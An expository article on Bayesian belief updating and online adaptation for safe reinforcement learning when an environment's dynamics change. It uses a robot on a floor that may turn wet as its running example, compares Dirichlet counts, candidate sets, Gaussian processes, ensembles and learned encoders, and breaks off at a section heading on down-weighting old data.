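# Bayesian belief updating and online adaptation for safe reinforcement learning in changing environments

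## Why a safe agent needs a belief about its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error how to earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the agent may cause or risk. Most theory in both fields assumes that the environment's rules stay the same. In practice, floors get wet, motors wear and loads shift, so the agent must work out from its observations how the environment behaves now in order to stay within its limits. In Bayesian methods, the agent has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might behave, and revises it as evidence comes in.

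*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rover on Mars. Engineers can train the rover under conditions that resemble Mars, but it will meet terrain that nobody simulated, and its parts will degrade over a long mission. It has to adapt while it drives, and damage during that time could end the mission. Coursey and colleagues observe that safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment. When they ran existing methods on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed, the methods generally could not both stay within the safety limits and retain earlier skills.

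### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves), a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route brought the agent there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability to every available action. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

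return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the usual goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce.

The agent typically does not know P. A designer can write down the reward and list the actions that the motors allow, but the agent has to find out how the wheels grip a particular floor.

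### Three ways to state safety

This model allows a policy to collect its reward in dangerous ways, so safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. For most purposes, three families are enough: a limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of a violation, and a condition that must hold at every step.

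The budget version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. The policy must then satisfy

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d.

Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to cost having the same mathematical form as reward, which lets an algorithm combine the two in a single weighted sum and reuse standard reinforcement learning methods.

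A limit on expected damage constrains only the average across episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a very small problem. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. With an expected-damage budget of c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each turn. For a budget of 5, that probability is 5/6 and the damage averages exactly 5, but a sixth of episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than ten units. A policy under a strict limit of 5 does exactly five units of damage in every episode and earns the same average reward, so it is the only usable policy of the two if ten units would break the machine.

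A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require the robot to stay inside a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They point out that a suitable cost budget can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. The probability of at least one unsafe visit never exceeds the expected number of unsafe visits, so a budget of 0.05 expected visits (undiscounted) guarantees a violation probability of at most 5%. However, a policy can meet the 5% limit and still exceed the budget. Suppose a robot gets stuck in an unsafe area in one episode out of a hundred and spends 50 steps there. Its violation probability is only 1%, but its expected number of unsafe visits is 0.5, ten times the budget. Algorithm designers often accept this conservatism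 because, as Wachi and colleagues note, joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly.

State-wise constraints are stricter still. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the condition as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every time t, where h is zero or negative exactly in the safe region. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider such constraints essential for tasks like autonomous driving and robot manipulation. A low average number of collisions does not rule out a collision at a particular junction. The condition makes sense in a deterministic model, where the state and action determine what happens next, but randomness can make it impossible to meet. If every step on a floor carries some chance of a slip, an agent can guarantee that it never slips only by standing still. Zhao (2024), in *Absolute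 State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, calls hard state-wise guarantees intractable for an agent that learns without a model of its environment, and aims instead to satisfy the constraints with high probability.

These families can work together. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns a budget into a per-step limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. If the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and 30 steps remain, each remaining step may cost at most 0.1.

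### What can change

A policy's expected cost, its violation probability and the states it reaches all depend on the transition function P. The same policy may stay well within its budget on a dry floor and exceed it on a wet one. The definitions extend fairly easily to a changing environment. Coursey and colleagues index the transition function, reward, costs and limits by the current conditions, and require the policy to satisfy the limits under present conditions and all earlier ones. Guarantees are harder to extend. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation throughout training with high probability, but they assume a single transition function that is unknown and fixed, so the bound no longer applies if the environment changes partway through.

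How an agent should respond depends on the kind of change, and three kinds recur in the literature.

Drift is gradual, as when the treads of a robot's wheels wear down over months. The survey *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a model by Lecarpentier and Rachelson that treats the environment as a series of ordinary Markov decision processes and limits how much the transitions and rewards can change from one to the next. Under that assumption, small changes can add up, so data that are slightly wrong after a day may be very wrong after a year.

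A changepoint is an abrupt change in the environment. If somebody spills a bucket of water, for example, data collected on the dry floor no longer describe the floor the robot is on. Coursey and colleagues study such changes by removing a leg from a simulated running robot and later restoring it, with a change every million time steps. They assume that the agent is told when each change happens. This is a reasonable way to study adaptation in isolation, but a robot on a real floor usually gets no such notice.

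In the third case, the environment changes between episodes but stays fixed within each one. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes a family of tasks whose dynamics depend on a hidden vector of numbers, which is drawn at the start of each task. A robot that cleans a different building every night faces roughly this problem, because each floor has its own grip, which the robot cannot observe directly. All its observations from one night depend on the same hidden value, so it can pool them. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) mentions an extension in which the parameter also evolves across episodes. In that setting, the history of past nights helps to predict the grip of tonight's floor.

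The three can overlap, and the agent itself may cause the change. Tomashevskiy's survey distinguishes changes caused by external factors from those caused by the learning agent, as when a robot wears out its wheels by driving.

### Bayes' rule on a slippery floor

An agent that keeps only a single best estimate of how its environment behaves, even if it updates that estimate, loses track of how much evidence supports it. Suppose a robot estimates its chance of slipping as the fraction of its steps on which it has slipped. It will estimate zero after three steps without a slip, and also after 300. The estimate is much better supported after 300 steps, and a safety decision should take that difference into account.

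It is debatable whether this makes a probability distribution strictly necessary. Adaptive control, an older branch of engineering, adjusts a controller's parameters online, and Coursey and colleagues credit it with provably optimal control in non-stationary environments. But the traditional methods require a known model structure and often assume that the unknown part enters linearly. Where such knowledge is missing, a belief is one way to represent the uncertainty explicitly, although it also requires assumptions, including the choice of prior.

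The prior is the belief that the agent holds before the observations in question. Write θ for the unknown features of the environment. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior:

P(θ | data) = P(data | θ) × P(θ) / P(data)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a given θ predicts what the agent saw. The update shifts probability toward values that predicted the data well. The denominator averages the likelihood over every possible θ, so that the probabilities add up to one. This average is often hard to compute. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains the standard way to avoid this difficulty in simple cases, which is to pair the likelihood with a prior that gives the posterior the same form as the prior. The update then requires changing only a few numbers.

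A robot crossing a floor slips on each step with some unknown probability p. Before it has any data, it treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so its prior is uniform, or Beta(1, 1). Its belief after any number of steps is Beta(α, β), where α is one plus the number of slips and β is one plus the number of safe steps. The mean of this belief is α/(α + β). If the robot takes 98 steps without slipping, the likelihood is (1 − p)⁹⁸. Multiplying this by the uniform prior and normalizing gives Beta(1, 99), which has a mean slip probability of 1% and most of its probability near zero.

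Then the floor gets wet, and the true chance of slipping becomes 30% per step. The robot now has an 83% chance of slipping at least once in the next five steps. Its belief is still Beta(1, 99), because it has not yet observed anything on the wet floor. The 98 dry steps are out of date, but they still count as much as before.

The robot also has a safety rule that lets it step only if it is 90% confident that the slip chance p is under 10%. The uniform prior fails this test because it puts only 10% probability on values of p below 10%. So the 98 dry steps must have come from another source, such as supervised trials. In safe learning generally, a strict rule combined with an uninformative prior can prevent an agent from taking the steps that would supply the evidence it needs.

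The rule also applies only to single steps, and a crossing takes many. If the chance of slipping were just under 10% on each of 20 steps, the robot would slip at least once in about 88% of crossings. At 1% per step, it would slip at least once in about 18%. To limit the risk over a whole crossing, a designer would need a chance constraint over the episode or a far lower limit per step.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

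The two percentages in the robot's rule refer to different kinds of uncertainty. The 10% limits the randomness of the floor itself. Even someone who knew p exactly couldn't predict whether the next step will slip, and this irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric. The 90% concerns the robot's uncertainty about p, which is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce.

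For the floor the split is exact. Count a slip as 1 and a safe step as 0. The variance of the next outcome, as the robot's belief predicts it, is the sum of two terms:

variance of next outcome = E[ p(1 − p) ] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the average randomness of the floor, and Var(p) is the spread of the belief about p. Under the uniform prior they are 1/6 and 1/12, so uncertainty about p accounts for a third of the total. Under Beta(1, 99) that share falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and almost all the remaining uncertainty appears to be due to chance.

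That tiny share is correct only if p has not changed. The calculation measures uncertainty about a fixed slip chance, so it would give the same result a second after the bucket tipped over, when the robot knows very little about the floor. Low epistemic uncertainty in a model that assumes no change is therefore weak evidence of safety in an environment that does change. To do better, the model has to include the possibility of change.

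### When the belief joins the state

The agent can also use its belief to plan, because its actions determine what it will learn. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto give the example of dividing twenty flips between two coins with unknown biases to get as many heads as possible. Sometimes it is best to flip the coin that currently looks worse, in case it turns out to be better.

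A smaller version is easy to work by hand. A player has two flips and wants as many heads as possible. One coin is known to land heads 55% of the time. The other has an unknown bias with a uniform prior, so its expected chance of heads is 50%. Flipping the known coin twice yields 1.10 heads on average. Flipping the unknown coin first yields an average of 0.5 heads on that flip. If it lands heads, its expected chance of heads rises to 2/3 and the player flips it again. If it lands tails, that chance falls to 1/3 and the player switches to the known coin. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 1.108. The unknown coin is slightly better to flip first, despite its lower expected chance of heads, only because the result gives information about its bias. This information would be more useful with more flips left.

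The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, usually credited to Duff's *Optimal learning* (2002), extends this reasoning to any Markov decision process with unknown dynamics by including the belief in the state. The enlarged state, which Duff and Barto call a hyperstate and others an information state, pairs the physical state with the current belief. For the floor robot, one such pair is a position and the belief Beta(1, 99). If the robot steps, then with probability 99/100 it reaches the next position and the belief becomes Beta(1, 100), and with probability 1/100 it slips and the belief becomes Beta(2, 99). Since the next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, the result is again a Markov decision process, now with known transition probabilities. An optimal policy for it balances reward against information without a separate exploration bonus. *A Survey of Exploration Methods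 in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this policy as Bayes-optimal for the unknown environment. An agent following it generally earns less reward than one that knew the dynamics from the start, because it uses some of its actions to learn them.

The enlarged problem can be solved exactly only in tiny cases. Each step can lead to any physical state and raise a different count in the belief, so the number of reachable state-belief pairs grows by a factor of |S|, the number of physical states, at every step. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the total as |S|ᵗ for a planning horizon of t steps. Ten states and ten steps already give ten billion pairs. Duff's thesis instead uses simulation and function approximation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) samples possible futures and proves that its answer converges to the Bayes-optimal one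 as the number of samples goes to infinity, but a robot has time for only a limited number before it must choose its next step.

If a good policy looks bad at first, an agent that plans as if the mean of its belief were the truth may never gather the data that would correct that impression, even if it updates its belief after each action. Duff and Barto relay this old objection to the shortcut. The problem is worse for a cautious robot. Once it refuses to step on a wet floor, it gets no more slip data and may never find out that the floor has dried.

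The Bayes-adaptive process needs two changes before it suits a safe agent in a changing environment. First, it needs a safety constraint, because its objective contains only reward and nothing prevents the agent from running a dangerous experiment to gain information. Second, it needs to allow for changing dynamics. In Duff's count-based form the counts only ever increase, which is right for fixed dynamics but wrong after a spill. A more general formulation treats the unknown parameter as a hidden part of the state that may itself change over time. Bayes' rule still applies, provided the designer specifies how the parameter is likely to change. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* notes that inference is much simpler when the parameter stays fixed for the duration of a task, and an agent that allows for change loses that simplification.

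### The working loop

In operation, the agent runs a loop instead of solving the full planning problem at each moment. For the floor robot, the loop goes as follows.

1. Observe. The robot takes a step, or tests the surface in some gentler way, and records whether it slipped.
2. Update the belief. Bayes' rule turns the record into a new distribution over the slip chance, ideally one that allows for the floor having changed.
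3. Estimate the risk. From that distribution the robot computes the probability that the slip chance is under 10%.
4. Permit or block the action. At 90% or more the step goes ahead. Below that, the robot does something else, such as stopping or taking another route.
5. Adapt the policy. The robot changes how it chooses actions in future, perhaps with a slower gait, so that it proposes fewer steps that the rule would block.

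Errors in each stage carry over to the next, so the order matters. If the robot's belief is out of date, even a careful risk calculation can let it walk onto the wet floor.

Tomashevskiy's LILAC+ is a recent published system that uses a similar loop, although it does not keep a full posterior. It estimates the current conditions from recent history, forecasts how they will change, and builds safety constraints to match. It then checks each proposed action against those constraints, replaces any that fail, deducts the cost incurred from the remaining budget, and may update the policy and the estimator with the new data. In a simulated highway-merging task, it had fewer safety violations than versions with fixed constraints or none. Tomashevskiy states that its safety properties hold only if the estimates and forecasts are accurate enough, changes in the environment are bounded over the safety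 horizon, and there is always at least one safe action or a workable fallback.

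## What the belief is about and how it is stored

The floor robot's belief fits in two numbers because it concerns a single quantity, the chance of a slip. Most agents need a belief about a whole transition function, which may cover thousands of situations. Designers usually store such a belief in one of four ways: as counts of observed transitions, as probabilities over candidate environments, as a Gaussian process, or in neural networks. The choice determines how much the agent can learn from one observation about situations it has not tried, and when its error bars will be too narrow.

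### Counts of observed transitions

If the environment has a finite list of states, the agent can keep a separate tally for every pair of state and action. Suppose a step forward can end in one of three ways: the robot reaches the next tile, slides past it, or falls. The agent then has three unknown probabilities that add up to one. The Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, represents a belief about them with one positive number α per outcome. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use this model for safe exploration and derive its update from Bayes' rule. When an action leads to outcome k, the agent adds one to αₖ and leaves every other count alone. Writing α₀ for the sum of the counts, the belief about the probability pⱼ of outcome j has

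mean = αⱼ / α₀

variance = αⱼ (α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀² (α₀ + 1)).

Suppose the robot starts with a count of one for each outcome. After five normal steps and one slide, the counts for normal steps, slides and falls are 6, 2 and 1. The estimated chance of a fall is 1/9, or 11%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the next step ends in a fall, the counts become 6, 2 and 2, the estimate rises to 20%, and the standard deviation rises to 12 points. A surprising observation can therefore increase the standard deviation, although over many observations it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) builds an exploration method on closed-form updates of this kind and proves that it learns nearly as efficiently as any method can, given suitable priors and fixed dynamics.

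Each update takes one addition. Storage is a bigger problem, because the number of counts grows with the square of the number of states. A floor of 100 tiles with four actions needs 40,000 counts. The counts also don't generalize across tiles unless the prior links them. Without that link, a slip on one tile leaves the belief about its neighbour unchanged, so the robot would have to test a wet floor tile by tile.

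While data are scarce, the error bars depend heavily on the prior. Even a uniform prior is not fully neutral, because it depends on how many outcomes the designer lists. With three possible outcomes, one of them a fall, the probability of a fall is 33% before any data. With 100 possible next states, one of them a fall, it is 1%. As with the Beta belief, data from before a change keep the error bars narrow afterward.

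### Candidate environments and hidden parameters

All the tiles of a wet floor are slippery for the same reason, and a belief about that common cause can learn from any of them. In the simplest version the designer lists a few candidate environments and the agent assigns a probability to each. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, give the exact update. If b(z) is the current probability of candidate z, then after a new observation

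new b(z) = P(observation | z) b(z) / Σ P(observation | z′) b(z′),

where the sum runs over all candidates z′.

Suppose the candidates are a dry floor, with a 1% chance of slipping per step, and a wet floor, with a 30% chance. The robot starts out 95% sure that the floor is dry, and then it slips. Multiplying each candidate's probability by its chance of slipping gives 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for dry and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for wet. Dividing each by their sum gives 39% for dry and 61% for wet. The chance of slipping on the next step, averaged over both candidates, rises from 2.5% to 19%. A robot with the belief Beta(1, 99) would have moved from 1% to 2% after the same slip. The candidate set allows the faster reaction because the designer has already told the robot what a wet floor is like.

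That knowledge may be wrong. Suppose the true slip chance is 8%, perhaps because of a thin film of dust, and the robot slips 16 times in 200 steps. Starting from the same prior, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 220,000 to 1 in favour of the dry floor, even though the robot should have slipped only about twice on a dry floor. Neither candidate is right, but the dry one fits slightly better on average at each step, and this advantage accumulates over the 200 steps. A Beta belief that started from a uniform prior would have a mean of 8.4% on the same data. Bayes' rule only compares the listed candidates with each other, so the designer needs to check separately whether any of them predicts the data acceptably.

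The agent computes one likelihood per candidate at each step, which is cheap for a short list. Lists grow quickly, though: twenty values each for friction, mass and load already make 8,000 combinations. A continuous hidden parameter avoids the list. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* models the change in the state as a weighted sum of functions that all tasks share, with weights that differ from task to task. With a single weight w, the model reads

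change in state = w f(s) + noise,

where f is known from earlier tasks and the noise has variance σ². A Gaussian belief about w needs a mean μ and a precision P, which is one divided by the variance. One observed change Δ updates them as follows:

new P = P + f(s)² / σ²

new μ = (P μ + f(s) Δ / σ²) / new P.

The size of f(s) determines how informative the observation is, so the robot learns a lot about grip from braking hard and nothing from standing still. The observed change Δ appears only in the formula for the mean, so the error bar narrows by the same amount whether the robot stops where it expected to or three times as far away.

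*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* tests the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The model learned its shared functions from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then estimated the weights for each of 25 combinations from 50 observations. Its mean squared error in predicting the change in the pole's angular velocity was about a fifteenth that of a model trained only on the 50 new observations, and about a sixth that of a model that pooled the earlier data without distinguishing between poles. To keep the online update fast, the method treats the learned functions as exact, which makes its error bars too narrow. It also assumes that the agent knows when a new task begins. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a more general definition, in which the hidden parameter can change during an episode according to its own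 transition function.

### Gaussian processes

Hidden-parameter models require some knowledge of how the parameter affects the dynamics. A Gaussian process does not need this knowledge and represents a belief about an unknown function directly. The function might map a state and action to the next state, or a driving speed to the distance left before an obstacle after braking. The main assumption is the kernel k(z, z′), which specifies the covariance between the function's values at inputs z and z′ before any data are observed. A typical kernel is large for nearby inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart, so a braking test at 1.0 metre per second can be informative about braking at 1.1 but provide little information about braking at 3.

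Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, use one Gaussian process for each dimension of the state. Given past observations y, the posterior at any input z has

mean(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

Here k(z) lists the kernel values between z and every past input, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the past observations, and those with inputs similar to z usually get the most weight. The variance is its prior value k(z, z) minus the reduction due to the data.

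With one observation, the formulas reduce to simple fractions. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the robot observes a value of 0.5. At a new input whose kernel value with the tested input is 0.9, the mean is 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.41 and the variance is 1 − 0.81 / 1.1 = 0.26. At an input with a kernel value of 0.1, the mean is 0.05 and the variance is 0.99. An observation of 5 instead of 0.5 would give the same variances, because y does not appear in the variance formula.

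Gaussian processes are popular in safe learning because a theorem justifies their error bars. Iten and colleagues state it for fixed dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean at every input at once. The multiplier β grows with the noise, with how much the data could reveal about the function, and with an assumed limit B on the function's complexity.

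The theorem's guarantee does not hold if B is too small or the kernel is unsuitable. For example, a model with a smooth kernel will interpolate across the sharp edge of a puddle with low variance. The guarantee also does not hold after the environment changes. Iten and colleagues point out that the variance can then stay small while the prediction error is large. Rules for discarding old data and kernels that include time address this problem.

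The computation is also slow for large datasets, because inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. Ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* therefore reduced its cart data to 750 representative points. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) discusses several approximations for larger problems, including sparse Gaussian processes, kernels built on neural networks, and ensembles.

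### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks can learn from camera images and very large datasets, but an ordinary network returns a prediction without any measure of what it has yet to learn. An ensemble adds one. The designer trains several networks on the same task, each from different random initial weights, and compares their predictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas for M networks f₁, …, f_M:

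mean(s, a) = (1/M) Σ fₘ(s, a)

disagreement(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − mean(s, a)‖².

Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where data are plentiful and constrains them less elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made the approach well known in reinforcement learning. Its networks predict a distribution over the next state, which also captures aleatoric uncertainty. On a simulated running robot, the method matched two leading model-free algorithms with 1/8 of the data used by one and 1/125 of the data used by the other.

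An ensemble has no simple formula for updating the belief after a single observation. The observation joins the dataset, and the belief changes only when further training adjusts the networks' weights. An ensemble of M networks, often five, takes roughly M times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) treats the ensemble members as samples from a posterior over world models, which are learned models that predict how the environment will respond. The paper assumes that the true dynamics lie within the range of plausible models, and acknowledges that this is hard to verify in practice. Five networks trained on a dry floor might predict stopping distances between 0.48 and 0.52 metres. If the robot needs 1.5 metres on a wet floor, their close agreement is misleading, because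 all five learned from the same dry-floor data.

Recent tests give mixed results on how often this happens. *UNIQ* (2026) describes disagreement as low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, although its scale varies between tasks and needs correction. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found disagreement useful in a much narrower range of conditions in one family of world models. Its correlation with prediction error was 0.678 on data from the task policy but 0.027 on data from random behaviour, which is too weak to support any conclusion. The second figure matters more for safety because an agent needs the warning most when conditions have moved away from its training data.

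Small errors also build up over long predictions, because a planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to obtain the next. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied world models that predict in a compressed internal representation. Over long horizons, ensemble disagreement no longer reflected the accumulated error, and the models overestimated the reward. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, likewise report that disagreement can stay small while predictions depart from what the robot observes. They base their safety margin on the observed errors instead.

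A signal may rank situations correctly but have the wrong scale, which matters for a rule such as "90% confident that the slip chance is under 10%". *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) checks the scale for a robotic world model by dividing each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation. If the error bars are Gaussian and well calibrated, about 68% of these ratios lie between −1 and 1. Overall, the model's uncertainty ranked errors correctly but had the wrong scale. The ranking did not hold in every test, however. On four independent trajectories, the correlation between epistemic uncertainty and error one step ahead was positive in only 23 of 45 dimensions, about what chance would produce.

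Designers can correct the scale of a model's predicted uncertainty after training. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets aside a tenth of the data after each episode for temperature scaling, which widens or narrows the predicted spread to match errors on held-out data. Because those data predate any later change in the environment, the correction may not hold after one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also warns that good average calibration can hide dangerously poor calibration in some conditions. For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 95% intervals, 990 on dry floor and 10 on wet. It can miss all 10 wet cases and 40 dry ones and still achieve exactly 95% coverage.

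For a safety rule, then, disagreement works better as a reason for caution than as a probability.

### Encoders in place of Bayes' rule

A neural network can also learn to update the belief. The agent trains in many related environments, and an encoder learns to turn recent experience into a Gaussian over a latent context, a short vector that stands in for the hidden parameter. Nobody has to specify what the vector's entries mean. After training, one pass through the network replaces the explicit Bayes' rule calculation. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because most of the computation is done once, during training.

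Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced a widely used version, PEARL. Its encoder converts every observed transition into its own Gaussian over the latent context and multiplies these together. In one dimension, if transition n contributes a Gaussian with mean mₙ and variance vₙ, the belief has

1 / variance = Σ 1 / vₙ

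mean = variance × Σ mₙ / vₙ.

The agent draws one value from this belief, acts on it for an episode, and then updates the belief with what it observed. On six simulated control benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods.

The product does not depend on the order of the transitions, which is a problem in a changing environment. Twenty safe steps followed by five slips produce the same belief as five slips followed by twenty safe steps, although the floor is probably wet in the first case and drying in the second. Each further transition also narrows the Gaussian, even if it contradicts the earlier ones. A designer can reduce these problems by giving the encoder only recent transitions.

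VariBAD, which Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) present in *VariBAD*, reads the transitions in order with a recurrent network, a network that carries a memory from step to step. A second network, the decoder, uses the latent context m to predict states and rewards. During training, the two networks maximize

E[ log P(whole trajectory | m) ] − KL( belief at step t ‖ belief at step t − 1 ).

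The first term rewards contexts that predict the whole trajectory, including the steps after t. The second measures how far the belief has moved and discourages changes that the data do not justify. The policy receives both the mean and the spread of the belief, so it can learn to act differently when the context is uncertain. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, VariBAD came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. But its training assumes one fixed task at a time, so the encoder has not learned to handle a floor that gets wet halfway through an episode.

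Exact Bayesian updating gives the correct posterior under the designer's model for any data. An encoder only learns to approximate that posterior on data like its training data, and Zintgraf and colleagues note that VariBAD lacks the formal guarantees of some earlier Bayesian methods. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes software for amortized inference, explains that on unfamiliar data a network's output can drift away from the true posterior and reflect the training data and the network's built-in tendencies, so that it no longer corresponds to any consistent Bayesian update.

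*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) separates two causes. In model misspecification, the designer's model cannot reproduce the real data distribution. This also affects exact Bayesian updating, as the dusty floor example showed. In a simulation gap, which is specific to learned inference, the model is adequate but the finite training set did not cover the relevant cases. Suppose a designer's prior allows any slip chance from 0 to 100%, but the simulated floors all happened to stay below 10%. If the real floor had a 30% slip chance, Bayes' rule would move the belief towards 30% as slips accumulated. The encoder might instead return a narrow Gaussian around "slightly damp", and nothing in its training prevents that.

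Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on tasks outside the training distribution the inference "will be wrong" and the policy will also be unable to interpret the changed belief. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure when physical parameters go beyond their training range, because the encoder then produces a context the policy was not trained on. Its remedy assumes that contexts from unfamiliar tasks lie farther from the centre of the training contexts. The method had the highest average return of six methods on unfamiliar tasks across eight families of simulated robots, but return measures reward, not safety. *BayesFlow 2* offers a similar check that compares summaries of the real data with those from training. Such checks can flag an unfamiliar environment, but the agent still needs another way to learn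 how it behaves.

Even in familiar environments, a single Gaussian may have the wrong shape. If dry floors sit at −1 in the latent space and wet floors at +1, a Gaussian wide enough to cover both has its peak near 0, which may correspond to no real floor. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026) describes one Gaussian as too simple for many collections of tasks and transforms it into more flexible shapes. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) reports that VariBAD failed on tasks where two contexts require opposite control actions and mistaking one for the other makes the agent fail at once.

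The table compares the four forms, with separate rows for the two neural approximations.

| Form of belief | Main assumptions | Scale | Trustworthiness of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet counts | Finite states; fixed transition probabilities; a reasonable prior | Small problems; storage grows with the square of the number of states | Exact for the chosen prior, but sensitive to it when data are few; too narrow after a change |
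| Candidate set or hidden parameter | The true environment belongs to the set or family; the parameter stays fixed during a task | Short lists or a few parameters; fast updates | Good inside the family; can be almost certain and wrong outside it |
| Gaussian process | The kernel suits the function; the complexity limit is correct; the function stays fixed | Moderate datasets and few input dimensions, unless approximated | Proven bounds under the assumptions; no response to a change in the function |
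| Neural ensemble | Training data cover the situations that matter; members make different errors | Images and large datasets; several times the cost of one network | Often ranks errors well near the training data; scale often wrong; unreliable far from the data |
| Latent-context encoder | New environments resemble those in training; a Gaussian is an adequate shape | Heavy training in advance; very fast updates afterwards | No general guarantee; can be narrow and wrong in unfamiliar environments |

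## Keeping the belief current when the environment drifts

When the floor got wet, the robot's belief was Beta(1, 99). Suppose it takes ten steps under supervision and slips on three of them. Bayes' rule adds three slips and seven safe steps to the counts and gives Beta(4, 106), which has a mean slip chance of 3.6%, while the true chance is 30%. A robot that started with a uniform prior would get Beta(4, 8) from the same ten steps, with a mean of 33%. The experienced robot has the worse estimate because its 98 dry steps still count in full.

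This is the stale-data problem. The update is correct if one fixed slip chance produced all 108 observations, in which case their age makes no difference. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) gives the equivalent result for linear regression with Gaussian noise, where updating the belief one observation at a time leads to the same final estimate as fitting all the data at once.

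The more old data there are, the longer the recovery takes. If the robot keeps slipping on 30% of its steps, its estimate takes about 93 wet steps to reach 15% and about 480 to reach 25%. After 980 dry steps instead of 98, it would take about 975 wet steps to reach 15%.

The error bars are misleading too. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022), in *BAM*, explain why with the law of total variance:

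variance now = expected variance after the next observation + variance of the updated mean.

The last term cannot be negative, so on average the agent's variance falls with every observation. This average is over the data the agent expects, so a surprise can still widen its belief. The three slips raise the standard deviation of the robot's belief from 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, but the true slip chance is still about 15 standard deviations from the mean. The Gaussian beliefs described earlier cannot widen even after a surprise.

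Nassar and colleagues tested plain Bayesian updating on a success rate that rose and fell between 20% and 80% over a cycle of 100 rounds, with 15 trials per round. The estimate settled near the cycle's average with extremely low variance, while the true rate kept changing.

### Giving old observations less weight

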